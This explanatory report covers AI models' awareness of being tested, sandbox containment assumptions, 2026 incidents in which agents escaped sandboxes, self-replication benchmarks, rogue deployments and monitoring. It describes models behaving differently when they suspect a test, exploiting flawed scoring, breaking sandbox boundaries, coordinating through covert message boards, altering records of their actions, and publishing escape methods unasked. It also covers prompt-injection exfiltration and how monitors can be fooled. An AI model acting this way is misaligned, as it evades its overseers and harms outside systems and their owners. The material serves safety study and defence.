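For a long time, researchers usually measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's output mentioned a possible test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. In the system card for Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's testing, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5. But it added, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Counting mentions alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the problem was shrinking.

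Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Training may have made models' written reasoning less informative. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally let the content of the reasoning influence the reward in about 7.8% of training episodes for its first Mythos model and for Opus 4.7. A model trained this way could learn to leave out thoughts that lower its reward while still acting on them.

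Researchers therefore also look for awareness in a model's activations. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading activations examine each record from its automated behavioural audits. A judge then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that the share of records scoring at least 6 has risen.

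| Model | Audit records in which awareness of a test influenced a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

An earlier figure of 7.6% for the first Mythos model is not directly comparable with the newer figures, because it counts single turns within the audits, while they count whole records. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a record of seven turns would have a 42% chance of containing at least one turn that did. The gap between the earlier and newer figures could therefore exist without any increase in awareness, and only the rise from 32% to 43% is a fair comparison.

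Models from other companies also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several leading Chinese models and scored Kimi K2.6 at 60%. Mythos 5.2 was assessed with a different method, so this score does not mean that Kimi K2.6 is more aware. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models were getting better at noticing tests, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

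### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model's awareness of being tested makes test results misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour, so the important quantity is the size and direction of that change. In a November 2026 post, cheema criticised the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving almost no estimate of either. The post also argues that the card leaves unclear how common test awareness is.

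Both criticisms seem right. By definition, the 43% covers records in which awareness influenced a choice, but that choice could range from adding a cautious remark to abandoning a harmful plan. Records with weak evidence of awareness, or with awareness unconnected to anything the model did, score 2 to 5 on the scale, so the total share of records with some awareness could be well above 43%. The tools that turn activations into text also sometimes invent details, so a judge may see an influence that wasn't there.

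Two experiments published earlier in the same month measured the effect of awareness more directly. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and added one line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

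Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, it exploited them. Peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. This is a reason for concern more than an established result, because the research took only a couple of days and the experiment with the added line used a single environment. If it holds up, it would also weaken Siren's evidence, because Siren is a set of honeypots.

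OpenAI tested more models and got a different result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents running on six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. For all six models, good responses were less frequent in safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use.

Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing its purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

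A difference in wording may explain part of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. Peralice's line told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which is a fairly strong hint about the benchmark's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen would also expect such a hint to matter more than a bare statement that a test was under way. The hint can't fully explain the results, though, since Fable 5.1 read the same line and kept cheating.

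Older evidence also suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Xiong and colleagues rewrote prompts in 2025 to look less like tests, deceptive answers from models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 fell by about 25% on average.

Siren's rates could therefore be too low or too high. A model that recognises a honeypot may stay inside the sandbox to pass the test, while one that takes the same scenario for a security puzzle, such as a CTF challenge, may exploit the weakness because it concludes that this is the intended solution. GPT-6 Astra often attacked in AISI's scenarios while correctly stating that its surroundings were fabricated, so recognising a test does not reliably make a model hold back.

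### Tests that models can't easily recognise

Anthropic could estimate the effect on Siren by running each scenario with no comment, with a statement of the test's purpose, and with a statement of a wrong purpose. If a model behaved the same way in all three versions, its awareness of being tested would matter little. A large difference would show the direction in which the ordinary results were likely biased. The added statement might itself seem odd to a model, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would take fairly little work because the scenarios already exist.

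Making tests more realistic reduces the clues that let models recognize them. OpenAI has built evaluations from real users' conversations with the identifying details removed, and models could barely tell them from actual use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because an agent can also examine the files, accounts and network around it, and each has to be convincing.

Training can undo the gain. Anthropic found that some of the honeypots it used to test Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled ones it had used in training. On those honeypots, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. Siren may face the same difficulty. Yang reports that Anthropic does not fully know why its newest models do better, but that its researchers suspect the cause is training examples and practice environments that teach models to respect boundaries.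 Such training could make models respect boundaries, or only teach them to recognize tests of boundaries. Scenarios that share nothing with the training material would help distinguish these possibilities, but Siren's scenarios are fixed, and Anthropic's developers see the results before every release.

Observing models in real use avoids some of these problems. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI runs fixed tests but also monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them. An agent doing a real job has less reason to suspect a test, and would often be wrong if it did. But its mistakes affect real systems, and monitoring may catch them only afterwards.

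## What sandboxes assume about the agent, and which assumptions hold

A sandbox is supposed to limit the damage when training and instructions fail to prevent an agent from behaving badly, so it should work even if its builders have misjudged the agent. In practice, builders rely on several assumptions about the agent and about their own work, and events in 2026 tested most of them.

### The boundary is configured as described

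This assumption failed through human error in Anthropic's CTF exercises. The environment had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about, so reaching the internet required no skill from the models. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

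Such mistakes are hard to avoid because developers keep changing their environments. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who describes thousands of environments in which any change can undo the security assumptions. If each change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a gap, the chance of at least one gap after 1,000 changes would be about 63%. The usual defence is to check the boundary before every run, because a check made when the environment was built soon goes out of date.

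A correctly configured boundary can also fail if the agent is skilled enough to break it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the Hugging Face attack, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox depended on. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester at the security company Trail of Bits, who was convinced by GPT-5.6-Cyber's success rate that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester's explanation was that even harmless-looking features give the agent more to attack.

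The defence against a skilled agent is to use several layers of controls. OpenAI's technical report on the attack concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that controls should be independent of one another. If two layers each fail in 5% of runs and the failures are unrelated, both fail in only 0.25% of runs. But if both depend on the same supporting service, one flaw in that service may defeat both.

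### The agent knows only what it is told

AISI's experiment with OpenClaw contradicts this assumption, since the agent worked out who was running it from details left in its sandbox. OpenAI's agents learned how their benchmark worked from its published description. The assumption failed in both cases mainly because of the agents' ability, although people had left the clues. Agents can also reach wrong conclusions, as OpenAI's did about their scorer.

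Secrecy is a poor defence, since removing the clues didn't stop OpenClaw. It is safer to assume the agent will discover whatever is in its environment, and to keep anything it must not have outside that environment.

Instructions can also mislead an agent. Anthropic now recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox fails to block access, the first wording still applies, but the second becomes false and may lead the agent to conclude that the internet it reaches is simulated. This reasoning is convincing, but Anthropic gives no experiment comparing the two wordings.

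### Agents in separate sandboxes are isolated

OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but found one another through a shared software server. OpenAI contributed to this failure by giving the agents shared access to the server, and the earliest message board, in May, didn't require a break-in. The agents also contributed, later using their hacking skills to get much further.

Two agents can communicate whenever one can change something the other can observe, and for AISI's agents a public website was enough. Isolation therefore depends on everything the sandboxes share, however strong each one is.

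The obvious defence is to remove shared services or make them read-only. OpenAI has removed the software server from the research environment involved. *deepy's shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, argues that well-designed read-only services should make coordination fairly easy to prevent, but notes that bugs in those services would remain a concern.

OpenAI thinks training contributed too. It trains some models to collaborate through an official communication tool, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests that the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, developers who train agents for teamwork should expect them to look for teammates even on solo tasks.

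### A written rule can stand in for an enforced one

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, part of the network was out of scope but still reachable, and most participants with an AI agent went there. The assumption that an agent will stay in scope fails because of how the agent behaves, since it takes no special skill to do something prohibited only by a written instruction. People also contribute to the failure by leaving what they prohibit within reach.

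Written rules still help, and in Siren they greatly reduced how often agents reached outside the sandbox. In experiments it called preliminary, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and harness from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even that reduction may not be enough at the scale of OpenAI's tests. If half of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 attackers, and one agent with a message board can recruit others.

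Enforcement has limits too. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and allowing authority only to narrow when one agent delegates to another. That would help with a database, where software can allow reading and block deletion, but it would help less with the old exports on the sales-report server, because software can't determine whether the accounts department still needs them.

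### Nothing of value inside means little risk

An agent with a network connection and some computing power can do damage even if every file around it is worthless. The organisations that Claude models harmed in Anthropic's security exercises were all outside the sandbox. Such exercises can seem safe because they typically contain only invented data. People misjudged this risk, and the agents' skill then determined how much damage followed.

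The same mistake can affect products. Docker, which makes widely used container software, keeps the user's credentials out of its virtual machines for agents, but it warns in its documentation that an agent can still affect the user through shared files and permitted connections.

Anthropic found a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork. Hidden instructions in a document could lead Claude to send the user's files to an outsider's Anthropic account, through an address that Cowork needed to function. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried a credential issued for that session. People assessing a sandbox should consider everything an agent could do from inside it, including through connections they have approved.

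### The agent will treat real systems as real

This assumption failed in the four Anthropic incidents because the models used poor judgement, encouraged by false instructions. Greater capability did not reliably prevent this. The assumption is also of limited use, because an agent can recognise a real system and attack it anyway. Mythos 5 did so in AISI's replays, even after the researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person.

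Testers can reduce the confusion by stating the scope and checking that the fictional companies in an exercise don't share names with real ones. Training also seems to have helped, since newer Claude models mostly did better in the replays. But builders have less control over an agent's beliefs than over anything else on this list, so a boundary should hold whatever the agent believes about its surroundings.

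### Anthropic's containment design

Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude starts from the same principle. A developer can limit the damage an agent does by supervising its actions or by restricting what it can do. Anthropic uses both but has put most of its engineering effort into restriction. Its rule is to design the environment first, then use training, instructions and classifiers to steer the model within it.

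Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is the clearest example, because the agent then can't leak them, whether the cause is a careless user, an outside attacker or the model's own initiative. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a weaker session credential, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own.

An agent often needs to use a service that requires a secret. Willison (2026) describes a common solution, in which the agent has only a placeholder and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real secret as each request leaves. The agent can then use the service without learning the secret. It could still misuse the service while connected, so the secret should grant as few rights as possible.

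Anthropic puts the environment first because defences in the model work only most of the time. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads. On one benchmark of these attacks, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker made 100 attempts, adapting to each failure, the success rate rose to 5 to 6%.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from the authorised user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak without anyone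 having to recognise the trick.

Strong sandbox boundaries can also make supervision less tiresome. Adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent could do more without asking.

Isolation has drawbacks. The isolation around Cowork kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Cowork's original design also made the whole product unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic has since moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept only the code the agent runs inside it. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security.

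Anthropic reports that, across its products, the standard isolation software held and the parts it had built itself failed. That is a good reason to use mature components where possible, but it doesn't show that they will hold against the models of late 2026. Trail of Bits' result suggests that some won't.

### Green's argument

By September 2026, many security specialists had concluded from these failures that AI companies needed better infrastructure, while many alignment researchers had concluded that a capable enough agent would eventually get around any sandbox. Green tried to settle the disagreement.

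Green agrees with the security specialists about what went wrong. OpenAI noticed warning signs in May but did too little about them, and Green doubts that any security team there had clear authority to overrule researchers. In Green's view, containment has never been done properly, so we can't judge from the incidents whether it would work.

But Green does not think that good containment would be enough. A useful agent needs information from the internet, databases and other tools, and most of those connections carry data in both directions. A completely sealed test is also easy for a model to recognise. Green likens a sandbox that has these connections to a prison with strong walls and an open front gate. The sandbox forces all data to pass through the connections, but somebody still has to inspect it.

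Agents produce far too much data for people to inspect, and people might not recognise disguised data anyway. Another model would have to inspect it instead. That model would need to be trustworthy and at least somewhat close to the agent in intelligence, so developers would again face the problem of building a model they can trust.

The claim about wardens is the most doubtful part of the argument. A warden has an easier job than the agent in some respects. It can compare actions with a written scope, see logs that the agent can't alter, and stop a run on suspicion alone. Fixed rules can handle some decisions without a model. Green is right that a warden can be persuaded, and cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents whose records it was reviewing. Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness with Mythos 5, but it flagged far more of the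 actions when researchers removed the agent's reasoning. So a model that nobody would trust with the agent's job may still make a useful warden.

Tasks also vary in how much outside information they require. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers, while a security test may need no outside connection. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, completed AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access.

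Green also worries about agents that are too obedient. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse read material from many people and can act on it. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a message and then passes them to other agents, the instructions could spread like a computer worm without any agent having to leave its sandbox. Green had not seen this happen outside research.

In support, Green describes an OpenAI agent that called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" and then joined after another agent posted "GO". This seems to combine two cases in OpenAI's account. The agent that used those words declined to take part, while another agent, which had expressed different qualms, joined after the "GO" message. The second case still supports Green's point, because the agent treated a peer's message as permission. Anthropic also ran into the danger during its February exercise. Staff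 had shared the malicious prompt in the company chat for discussion before someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat.

### The case for better walls

The best argument against Green is that the incidents mostly reveal ordinary security failings, which ordinary security work can fix. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have carried out this kind of escape with a suitable harness. On this view, the escape surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, also suspects that the escapes reflect how the companies approach security.

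Anthropic argues that mature security tools can restrict agents, which may be new but still act by reading files, opening connections and starting programs. Deepy argues that an agent would find it much harder to get through two standard layers of isolation than to find a bug in a service connected to the internet, so removing that service would eliminate the weakest point. An incident at the cloud company Modal offers some support. OpenAI's agents used computing power there because a customer had left a service open to anyone, but Modal says its own isolation held.

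Stronger barriers than today's may also be possible. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes Guillotine, a proposal by James Mickens and colleagues for a sandbox that would enforce its limits in hardware, keep powerful models off outside networks and include emergency shutdown mechanisms. The proposal provides no evidence yet that the sandbox would contain such models.

Supporters of this view can also point to weaknesses in wardens. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, according to Willison. In a few runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

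The case for stronger sandboxes is persuasive for agents that can do their jobs without outside connections, because most of the known failures involved a connection that somebody had left open, shared too widely or forgotten. The case is much weaker for agents that need connections, since Cowork's files leaked through an approved address without a breach of the sandbox. Green's argument applies to these agents, which include most of the ones people want to use.

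Deepy argues that security can be improved, but raises a different objection to relying on it. If companies pause only until their sandboxes are stronger, they may resume before they understand why their models misbehaved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly answers this objection by stating that the company's largest planned training run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

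### What evaluators changed after July

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. By the end of August, it had resumed the tests under a set of practices that it also follows internally, and had asked every organisation running such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to those practices. OpenAI and AISI also made changes.

| Change | Status | Evidence so far |
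|---|---|---|
| Check the isolation before every evaluation | Anthropic follows this and asks partners to | No published measure of how many faults the checks catch |
| State the scope as instructions | Anthropic follows this and asks partners to | Siren and the replays show that rules help, though reminders fade |
| Confirm that tasks are solvable | Anthropic follows this and asks partners to | Indirect, from the incidents |
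| Monitor runs live | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI has tested its monitor on past records |
| Allow internet access only with a reason | Anthropic's default; OpenAI and AISI have restricted access | AISI has run a demanding range without it |
| Stop a run automatically if staff don't respond | OpenAI was developing this in August | None yet |

In Anthropic's check of the isolation, the model due for testing first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. A failed attempt is reassuring but proves only that the model didn't find a way out in the time it had. Anthropic therefore suggests testing at length, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

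The case for giving agents solvable tasks rests on OpenAI's figures. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The unsolved tasks were also harder, so impossibility may not explain the whole difference. Testers can't drop every unsolved task, because those tasks measure progress. They can keep those with a known solution and give the agent an acceptable way to stop. This option worked well in Anthropic's replays when the agent had it early.

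Live monitoring is the most expensive of these changes. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Staff paged about the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's classifier acts sooner, blocking an attempt to escape or aggressively probe the environment before the command runs. It also ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has not published the classifier's detection or false-alarm rates.

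OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its detection of that kind of behaviour. A new kind of misconduct would be a harder test. People also have to act on the alerts. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and OpenAI's responders traced it to agents using the software server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

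Restricting internet access makes tests safer but less realistic. AISI provided internet access in July because a capable human attacker would have it. Anthropic now considers exceptions for unreleased models, but first works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside its scope.

A month after OpenAI announced the new controls, its isolation was evidently still incomplete. Green reports that in late September the company caught an agent using an unintended connection to reach an outside chatbot, and this time it paused training of the model, its latest internal one.

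## What has been shown about escape

News reports often say that a model has "escaped" when it does something its developers did not expect, but the word covers very different events. Suppose the agent repairing the nightly sales report is meant to stay on its own server. If someone forgot to close a connection to the payroll system, the agent can leave through it. If the company closed the connection and the agent gets past the block, it has broken a boundary. If the company lets the agent use a shared drive and the agent deletes another department's files there, it has acted out of scope without crossing any technical barrier. If the agent copies the model that runs it to a computer elsewhere and keeps working after the company switches the server off, it has left to run independently.

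The people who started an agent lose control of it only if it runs independently of them. There is no publicly known case of this happening outside a controlled test.

| Case | What the model did | Told to try? | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Used a path left open | No | Get a flag from a challenge that had failed to start |
| Claude Mythos Preview, in a safety test (April 2026) | Broke a boundary | Yes, but not to publish how | Carry out the request, then show that it had |
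| Claude Mythos Preview, in training (April 2026) | Got around network limits | No | Find a shortcut for the task |
| Claude models in Anthropic's CTF exercises, 2026 | Used a path left open | No | Capture a flag |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Broke a boundary | No | Learn how to fool a scorer |
| AISI's test agents, July 2026 | Acted out of scope where access was allowed | No | Solve a cyber range |
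| Self-replication tests, 2025 and 2026 | Copied a model to another machine | Yes | Complete the test |

The "No" entries mean only that nobody told these models to leave their sandboxes. Most of them had instructions to hack something, so breaking into computers was already part of their task.

### Two cases from before the summer

OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes an early version of o1-preview attempting a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge whose target had failed to start because of a bug. The model explored the network, found a control interface that a misconfiguration had left open, and used it to obtain the flag. OpenAI called this benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting, but said it had elements of power seeking because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. OpenAI also said that its infrastructure stayed secure and did not rely on the barrier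 the model had bypassed.

The model used an open path to do what the challenge asked, so ZME Science's description of the same episode as an escape from containment is misleading. But in most of the incidents of 2026, far more capable models also faced a broken task, looked for alternatives and found an unexpected opening.

A more serious case involved an early version of Mythos Preview. During a safety test, a simulated user told it to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services, and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

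The Next Web's headline *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) is accurate, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking the model acted on its own initiative. Anthropic notes that the sandbox was separate from the system running the model. Mythos Preview showed no ability to reach its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or any of the company's internal systems. The model's clearest misconduct was publishing its method, because by then it had already done everything the user wanted.

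Anthropic's training records are better evidence of what the model did unprompted. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions to download material that would shorten its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes. It used the same technique as in the safety test, so its escape in that test was not just a result of being asked. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used its access only for the task.

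Outside testers also put Mythos Preview in a harder sandbox, properly configured and running up-to-date software, and it found no new way out. In Anthropic's own tests, an early version refused to help steal model weights, even under pressure. This is only modest reassurance, because the tests lasted 24 hours and, according to Anthropic, did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which appeared later in internal use.

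### Whether it was all misconfiguration

In the 2026 Anthropic incidents, the models reached the internet through a connection that was open by mistake. Many people have dismissed the 2026 incidents as the result of badly configured tests, and that explanation fits these ones. Anthropic contrasted them with the incident at OpenAI, whose models had exploited a new vulnerability. It also said that none of its own models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

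The description fits the UK AISI case poorly because the open connection was deliberate, although some runs had faulty instructions. UK AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's systems.

The claim is wrong in OpenAI's case. OpenAI (2026) stated in July that the environment gave the models no direct internet access, and that they obtained it by finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Since nobody knew about the flaw, nobody could have configured the environment to remove it. OpenAI's later technical report describes at least three such flaws in the same service. It also reports that one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then got past a separate network control.

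Carelessness still made the attack easier. The agents used passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet, and some steps required only the ordinary rights OpenAI had given them. On July 19, agents inside OpenAI's own systems used a flaw that was already public. A company that had installed every update and removed the shared service would have left its agents far fewer weaknesses to exploit. Escape would have been harder but still possible, especially with tens of thousands of agents running.

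### Scores on self-replication

To run independently, an agent needs a copy of its model somewhere its developer can't switch it off. Since at least 2025, researchers have tested whether models can carry out parts of this process, always by asking them to try.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in all, which cover obtaining computing power and money, copying weights, and setting up agents that keep running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. *RepliBench* concludes that the models of the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

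The scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. An agent trying to survive on a real network might not get ten attempts at each step, since a failed attempt could alert someone.

AISI found that the models did well on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting computers or handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at the identity checks that banks require. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the leading models still did best at the early stages and struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in reality or would try to.

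*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, also found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication. Models had trouble retaining context and making decisions when several agents worked together. That finding is probably out of date, because OpenAI's agents coordinated for days in July 2026.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an agent could complete the whole sequence of breaking into a computer, copying a model's weights to it and starting a working replica that could attack the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes the study as reportedly the first demonstration of its kind.

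The 81% success rate is for Claude Opus 4.6 copying the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Opus 4.6 did not copy itself and had no access to its own weights. GPT-5.4, also copying Qwen, succeeded in 33% of attempts. When Qwen models copied their own weights, one version succeeded in 6 to 19% of attempts and a smaller, newer one in 33%.

If each copy in such a chain attacks *n* suitable machines and succeeds on each with probability *p*, it leaves *np* successors on average, and the number of copies grows only if *np* is greater than one. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack at least four suitable machines before somebody removed it, and at 6%, at least 17. A chain started by Opus 4.6 would not keep Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, because every copy after the first step would be a Qwen model.

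The machines were also easier to hack than most real ones. Palisade had made them vulnerable on purpose, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Outside experts told the publication that they worried less about runaway AI than about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. Their priorities make sense for now, because a criminal can supply whatever an agent lacks, including money, an identity and a computer to run on.

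### Links in the chain

Independent survival requires a series of steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Best evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a sandbox unprompted | OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 | – |
| Obtain computing power | Models rented it in tests, and OpenAI's agents used an outside company's exposed service | Obtaining enough to run a leading model for long |
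| Obtain money and an identity | Some success with simulated people | Passing identity checks or earning a steady income |
| Copy the model's weights | Done in tests with simple security or public weights | Taking a leading company's protected weights |
| Start a working copy | Done on deliberately vulnerable machines | Doing so on defended machines |
| Keep running while people try to stop it | Little | Surviving a determined shutdown |

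Money seems to have been an obstacle outside tests too. Mythos 5 failed to raise the money for a phone number during its exercise and used a free email service instead. An agent that rents its own computers would face such costs continually.

Another large gap, at least for closed models, is copying the weights. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, but they did so through small programs that took instructions from the agents. The models were still running on OpenAI's computers, and switching them off there would have left the programs without instructions. OpenAI has not reported that any agent copied out a model's weights. An agent running on an open-weight model would not have this problem, because its weights are already public, but the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

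The July attack also revealed ways for agents to persist without copying a model. After an outage, OpenAI replaced the shared software service on July 6, which erased the agents' messages. Two days later, agents had set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI notes that some of them ran on a model trained while an earlier board was available, so the model may have learned the habit during training. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator rights.

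OpenAI's staff responded on July 20 by removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabling 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, though it found one more version still in light use and stopped it on July 29. The company could therefore end the activity once it understood what was happening. But the agents had been trying to fool a scorer rather than resist a shutdown, so this was a fairly easy test of whether people could stop them.

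### Rogue deployments

An agent might not need to leave its developer's computers to escape control. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) considers rogue deployments, which are groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment inside an AI company could use the company's computers and the copies of the model already there, so the agents would not need to steal weights or pay for hardware.

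METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. Summarizing the findings, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering work whose results they could check easily.

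80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains the fairly mundane motive METR has in mind for agents. Training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, so an agent stuck on a hard task may want extra computing power to finish it or appear to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents left a sandbox, and in others they faked results or covered their tracks. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

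A METR researcher tested one company's defences more directly by working inside Anthropic for weeks and playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had planned in private notes. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read those notes as they read a model's written reasoning. METR judged that the most capable models would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because those models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing their plans down, or to write misleading ones.

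According to Futurism, the conclusion about hiding and sustaining a deployment applies to agents as of February and March 2026. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and companies have since released much stronger models. The July attack fits the conclusion but shows how much it depends on there being an "active investigation". OpenAI stopped the agents soon after it began investigating in earnest, but that was 11 days after they started the main message board. Staff had seen an earlier version of the activity in June and let the run continue.

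Those agents were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched them and paid for their computing power, and most stopped when their runs ended. But their actions were unauthorised and went largely unnoticed for more than a week.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, considers the attack a major warning and possibly the last clear one before a catastrophe. In a personal assessment after the investigation, Cotra compared it with publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating over several days on plans that continued beyond individual runs, and some altered the records of their own actions. Cotra judged that this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

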